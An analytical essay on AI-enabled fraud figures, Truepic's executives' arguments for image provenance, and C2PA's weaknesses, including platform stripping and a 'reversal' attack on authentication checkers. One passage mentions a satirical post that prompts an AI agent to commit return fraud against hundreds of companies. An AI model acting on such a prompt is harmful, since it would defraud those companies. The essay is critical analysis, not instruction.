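In its report on 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. There were 22,364, out of more than a million complaints with total losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). AI-related losses were $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and an insurer's camera app doesn't stop those scams. The FBI said the AI figures could be too low. They probably are, since victims may not know that a scammer used AI.

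Insurance photo fraud isn't among the ten costliest crime types that the FBI lists for 2025. This is only weak evidence that it is rare, because the list is based on complaints, and insurers can't report false photos they don't notice.

The forecast that generative AI fraud will reach $40 billion by 2027 comes from Deloitte. Its staff gave each of 26 fraud types in the FBI's data a risk score and assumed different growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for AI adoption. The result is an expert judgement that AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion", up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

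That starting figure can't be AI fraud alone. Satish Lalchand of Deloitte gave almost the same number, $12.5 billion, as the total US fraud loss for 2023, according to Equipment Finance News. So the $40 billion appears to be a forecast for fraud of all kinds, with AI driving the growth. RIMS, summarizing Truepic's guide, describes it as "fraud losses associated with generative AI", which sounds like a forecast of AI fraud alone.

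The table compares Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, starting from Lalchand's figure, with losses reported to the FBI.

| Year | Growth at 32% a year | Reported to the FBI | AI-related part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | Not counted |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion | Not counted |
| 2025 | $21.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

The forecast has predicted total losses well so far, though losses would now have to grow by about 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. Its claim about AI has much less support, because even if all of the AI-related losses in 2025 were new that year, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase since 2024.

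Higher estimates of AI fraud should also be treated with caution. The Consumer Federation of America tried to account for unreported crime and estimated 2025 losses at $148.2 billion online and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's total and its AI figure by the same factor, without separate evidence about AI.

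In *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, Ahmed (2026) claims that more than 1,500 deepfake incidents in 2026 caused $1.5 billion in direct losses. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. His figures average about $1 million per incident, compared with about $40,000 per AI-related complaint to the FBI, so his database probably overrepresents cases large enough to make the news.

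Truepic has also quoted fraud totals that are mostly not about AI. Its unsigned article *Visual risk is growing* cites $308 billion a year in US insurance fraud and $103 billion in fraudulent retail returns. Both figures cover every method of fraud, including ones that involve no photo.

### Insurers' own figures

Verisk (2026), a data company that serves insurers, found that 36% of consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, even if it broke the insurer's rules. A smaller share, 13%, thought it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never happened, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026). In the same survey, 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation.

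The 99% figure is less dramatic than it looks. An insurer that has seen one altered invoice counts the same as one that sees hundreds a week, and the category combines AI fakes with cheapfakes. Verisk also has an interest in the subject, because it sells image forensics and its claims software now offers Truepic inspections. Truepic cited the survey when it announced its partnership with Verisk.

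There is less data from actual claims. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* reports that the value of motor fraud detected by the British insurer Aviva rose by 39%, and that Aviva saw more claims with AI-generated images. But the increase also includes inflated repair bills, credit hire and injuries, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. NICB's *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* gives an older figure, a 300% rise in doctored claim photos at one British insurer in a single year. Without the starting number, that could mean a rise from 10 photos to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000.

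Some of the clearest cases involve no AI. According to Verisk, one appraiser sent an insurer 170 duplicates in two years, in claims worth over $1 million. A former truck-warranty executive told Truepic that people had sent in photos from the web and pictures of random parts lying around the shop.

Controlled capture would stop the web photos and make the appraiser take new ones. It wouldn't stop a mechanic from photographing the wrong broken part live in the app, unless the software or a reviewer matched the part to the vehicle. Insurers can also find duplicates without a special camera by searching a shared database of earlier claims, as Verisk does. Ordinary fraud like this gives McGregor a strong case for verified photos, even without deepfakes.

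## How Mounir Ibrahim makes the case to lawmakers

Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's head of public affairs, makes the company's case to governments. He was a US diplomat from 2009 to 2017, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, and was working at the embassy in Damascus when the Arab Spring began. He saw people beat protesters who were trying to record the violence on their phones. Later, as an adviser at the United Nations, he watched other governments dismiss similar pictures in the Security Council because nobody could prove they were authentic.

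Digital Trends interviewed both men in an early article. McGregor talked mainly about false photos that people accept as real, such as an insurance claimant's photo of another photo, while Ibrahim talked about real photos that people reject as false. He said of the Security Council members, "It was a way to shrug off responsibility."

Controlled capture can help with both problems only if the photographer uses it. An insurer can refuse unverified photos, but if the Security Council did the same, it would throw out most pictures from a war, including genuine ones.

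Ibrahim's remark also suggests a limit to what proof can do, since a government that wants to avoid responsibility can look for another excuse. BreakerMag's *Deepfakes Are Becoming Scarily Realistic. Cue Blockchain* describes a 57-second plea for help from Idlib, Syria, recorded with Truepic's app. The video got more than 120,000 views after Al Jazeera English shared it, and Truepic's page for it showed green check marks for the tests it had passed. We can't tell from the view count whether the check marks convinced anyone who had doubts.

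In 2018 the Wall Street Journal published an article proposing to use blockchain to hold Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, accountable. Ibrahim (2026) links to it in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* and says he wrote it. McGregor's IADAS biography calls him a guest writer for the same newspaper but doesn't name an article. The two may have shared the byline, or McGregor may have written something else. Crediting the Assad article to Ibrahim alone is safest unless the byline also names McGregor.

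### Three appearances before Congress

The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024) is the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 8 November 2023. Ibrahim told the members that the liar's dividend was "one of the biggest challenges we have", along with non-consensual pornography. His evidence was mostly his own experience in Damascus and at the UN. He suggested that government raise public awareness, pass laws that encourage transparency, and attach provenance to its own communications.

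The members asked mostly about pornographic deepfakes. Ibrahim proposed that the makers of AI models mark everything the models generate, so that the police can trace it. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told the same hearing that provenance and detection matter less for these deepfakes, because "real versus fake is often beside the point". Gregory is right about the victim, since a label saying AI made the picture doesn't undo the humiliation. A mark might still help the police find the service that made the picture, but Ibrahim acknowledged that many of these pictures come from open-source models, whose users can often switch the marking off.

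Three weeks later, on 29 November, Ibrahim submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI. *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ibrahim, 2023) concentrates on whether different companies' systems can read one another's marks. He argued that a watermark works well on a platform that has the decoder, but other platforms can't read it. If the platform publishes the decoder, attackers can use it to remove or add watermarks. He recommended an open standard, C2PA, and asked government to adopt it early and fund research on how to explain the standard to the public.

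His best evidence came from Ukraine, where Truepic and Microsoft had supplied a capture system to a local organisation, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters. The organisation documented damage to more than 600 cultural heritage sites and says prosecutors opened at least 10 investigations using the images. This is more encouraging than the Security Council example, because prosecutors have to care where evidence comes from. But they might have opened the same investigations with ordinary photos, and an organised survey team is much easier to equip than a crowd of protesters.

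A year later, Ibrahim's subject was much closer to McGregor's. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Ibrahim (2024) told a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 19 November that fakes were reaching people who lack the resources to debunk them. He mentioned deepfakes of school leaders in New York and Maryland making racist remarks, and tools that users of the message board 4chan had shared for making deepfakes of people at Louisiana parole hearings.

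These cases are hard to solve with provenance because a head teacher can't produce a signed recording that proves they never said something. Provenance would help only if the public came to distrust unsigned recordings, including genuine ones.

The figures in the testimony vary in quality. Ibrahim cited a survey across 10 countries in which 2.2% of respondents said they were victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to making or sharing it. He also cited rises of 3,000% in deepfake phishing and 700% in deepfake incidents at financial technology firms, without giving the starting numbers. He asked for money for education and research, more hearings, and attention to existing recommendations on provenance. He also encouraged the senators to see provenance as a way for government and business to save money, which is close to McGregor's pitch to insurers.

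Truepic would benefit from wider use of C2PA. Ibrahim disclosed in his 2024 testimony that the company supplies the certificate authority behind the signatures on ChatGPT's images. However, his requests to Congress were mild. He said in 2023 that platforms "must not strip" C2PA data, but he did not use any of the three appearances to ask for a law to stop them.

### Images that AI uses to make decisions

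In his October 2026 article, Ibrahim goes further and argues that companies and governments should authenticate images before letting AI make consequential decisions based on them. He cites a Gartner finding that 27% of organisations expect AI to make decisions mostly without human intervention by 2028, and the Verisk survey, in which only 32% of insurers felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. He doubts that AI will learn to catch fakes by itself, partly because it can't reliably detect cheapfakes such as a changed date.

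Most of this applies to human decisions too, since a fake photo can fool a claims adjuster. But with an automated system, nobody will notice a shop's display case behind the ring, and a trick that works once may work hundreds of times. Ibrahim mentions a satirical post that told an AI agent, in a single prompt, to commit return fraud against hundreds of companies.

The proposal is practical for insurance claims but much less so for drone strikes, which Ibrahim also mentions. An army can authenticate images from its own drones, but not a video a bystander posts online. If the army's AI ignored that video, it might miss evidence that civilians were nearby. Ibrahim wants authenticated inputs "for all decisions of consequence", and a rule that strict would exclude the kind of unverified footage he saw people dismiss in New York.

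### How the two cases compare

| | McGregor | Ibrahim |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Insurers, lenders, retailers and manufacturers | Lawmakers and officials |
| Main harm | Companies accept false photos | People dismiss real images, and fakes deceive those who can't debunk them |
| Remedy | Controlled capture on a checked device | An open standard that every device and platform can read |
| Who must act | Companies that rely on customers' photos | Platforms, device makers and AI companies, with government educating, funding research and signing its own media |

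The table simplifies both men's positions. McGregor predicted in 2021 that doubt would spread to all digital media, which is Ibrahim's theme, and told Hendrix in 2023 that platforms needed to display provenance. Ibrahim's 2024 testimony and 2026 article are largely about fraud. The two men differ mostly in emphasis, as one would expect from a chief executive and a head of public affairs at the same company.

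The more important difference is that an insurer can adopt controlled capture without Instagram's help, while Ibrahim's remedy for the public internet can't work unless the platforms keep the data and show it to users.

### Whether C2PA records survive online

In 2023 Ibrahim called an interoperable open standard "the best option for transparency at internet scale". In the same statement, he said that most social media platforms strip data from files, and in 2024 he told the Senate that C2PA data is "easily lost" on platforms that don't support it. McGregor made a similar point in late 2025, writing that marks such as C2PA and SynthID "are often stripped or lost as images move across the internet".

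McGregor was writing about marks on AI-generated images. Later in the same article, he recommended C2PA for sealing photos from a verified phone. Such a photo can go straight from the app to the insurer without passing through a social network. Ibrahim was comparing ways to inform the public. C2PA could be the best of them and still work badly, and how badly would depend on the platforms.

In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, in March 2026, that used more than 200 images and videos.

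| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. But a platform can read a file's C2PA data, add its own label and then discard the data. The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep the data, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA data attached, to eight platforms. The test used only one video, but none of the eight kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication of where the video came from.

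Some failures come from companies using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta AI marks its images with a field from an older metadata standard. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. This supports Ibrahim's argument for a common standard. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, so it also shows that joining C2PA doesn't guarantee much. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok joined the committee in July 2026.

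A picture can also lose its C2PA data before it reaches social media. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, describe a North American newsroom whose photo software stripped the data. The vendor fixed the software, but the newsroom's publishing system still removed the data.

A Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, proposes a way to recover lost records:

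1. When software signs a file, it saves a copy of the C2PA record in a database and hides the record's ID in the picture as a watermark.
2. If a platform strips the record, a checker reads the ID from the watermark and retrieves the saved copy.
3. The checker computes the hash of the picture and compares it with the hash in the record.

The researchers considered 60 combinations of results from checking the C2PA record, the watermark and a "fingerprint", a looser kind of hash that stays similar after small edits. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file still had a valid record or the watermark led to a saved record with a matching hash.

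The third step often fails on social media because platforms usually compress pictures. The checker may then find the right record but can't confirm that the picture is unaltered. Young and colleagues advise against presenting such a result to the public as reliable. A journalist could still use the recovered record as a lead. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes a similar combination of C2PA data, watermarks and fingerprints.

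The study also describes a "reversal" attack, which bears on Ibrahim's concern about real photos. Someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant corner of a genuine atrocity photo, and the tool correctly records that AI modified it. If a crude checker then reports only that AI was involved, a government can cite the result as evidence that the photo is fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing users which part changed, along with a small copy of the original. Ibrahim's opponents in the Security Council were states, and Young and colleagues expect states and other sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat C2PA, watermarks and fingerprints.

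A California law may soon force some improvement. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. That is more than Ibrahim asked of Congress. But Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording could also lead platforms to display older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

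So McGregor's statement accurately describes the internet in 2026. Ibrahim's is a reasonable judgement about which approach could work best, but C2PA hasn't yet provided transparency at anything like internet scale.

### Gregory's objections

Gregory supports provenance, and WITNESS belongs to C2PA, but he has warned for years about side effects. Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* quotes his prediction that authentication would exclude people in the Global South, people with jailbroken phones, and probably women and people in rural areas. He also feared that it "might perpetuate data surveillance".

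WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) gives an example in which police record with equipment that authenticates their footage, while a protester at the same scene has nothing similar. If their accounts conflict, the police have the better proof even if the protester is telling the truth. Protesters who have an authentication app may also forget to use it under stress.

Jailbroken phones are the hardest case because Truepic excludes them deliberately. Ibrahim told BreakerMag that the company's app checks whether anyone has manipulated the phone's operating system. The check is meant to stop a forger from feeding the app a false image, and McGregor recommends device attestation for the same reason. But it may also turn away an honest witness who modified a phone to get around censorship.

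People without the technology could also lose credibility they have now. Kaye and Dixon write in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that a file's lack of C2PA data can by itself lower trust in the file. Young and colleagues mention recordings of human rights abuses as a case that may need other evidence. Gregory, who is also worried about surveillance, does not see signing every photo as a solution.

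Ibrahim doesn't seem to have answered Gregory directly, although they testified side by side in November 2023. He came closest in the Senate statement three weeks later, where he wrote that Truepic doesn't want C2PA data to be the default for real photos and that creators should decide whether to turn it on and what to include. California's rule for cameras and phones made from 2028 is similar. Manufacturers will have to offer the option, but users won't have to use it.

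This is a fair reply to the concern about surveillance but a weak one to the concern about exclusion. Ibrahim noted that roughly 85% of the world's population has access to a smartphone, but most smartphones don't have the expensive Qualcomm chip he was promoting. Signing also stops being a free choice if editors or courts start to expect it.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard partly addresses exclusion by letting the certificate reflect how secure the device is, so a less secure phone might still sign at a lower level. But Young and colleagues note that platforms may choose not to display low-security records, which would leave the phone's owner no better off.

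At the House hearing, Gregory asked for provenance to cover how someone made a picture, not who made it. Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, has since released a prototype that aims to verify a signature while protecting the signer's identity. This would help, but a time and place can identify a photographer even without a name. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that photographers going into hostile environments now carry cameras without C2PA because they fear someone could use the data to track them. Ibrahim's opt-in policy allows that choice, but those photographers then have no signature to offer when a government calls their pictures fake.
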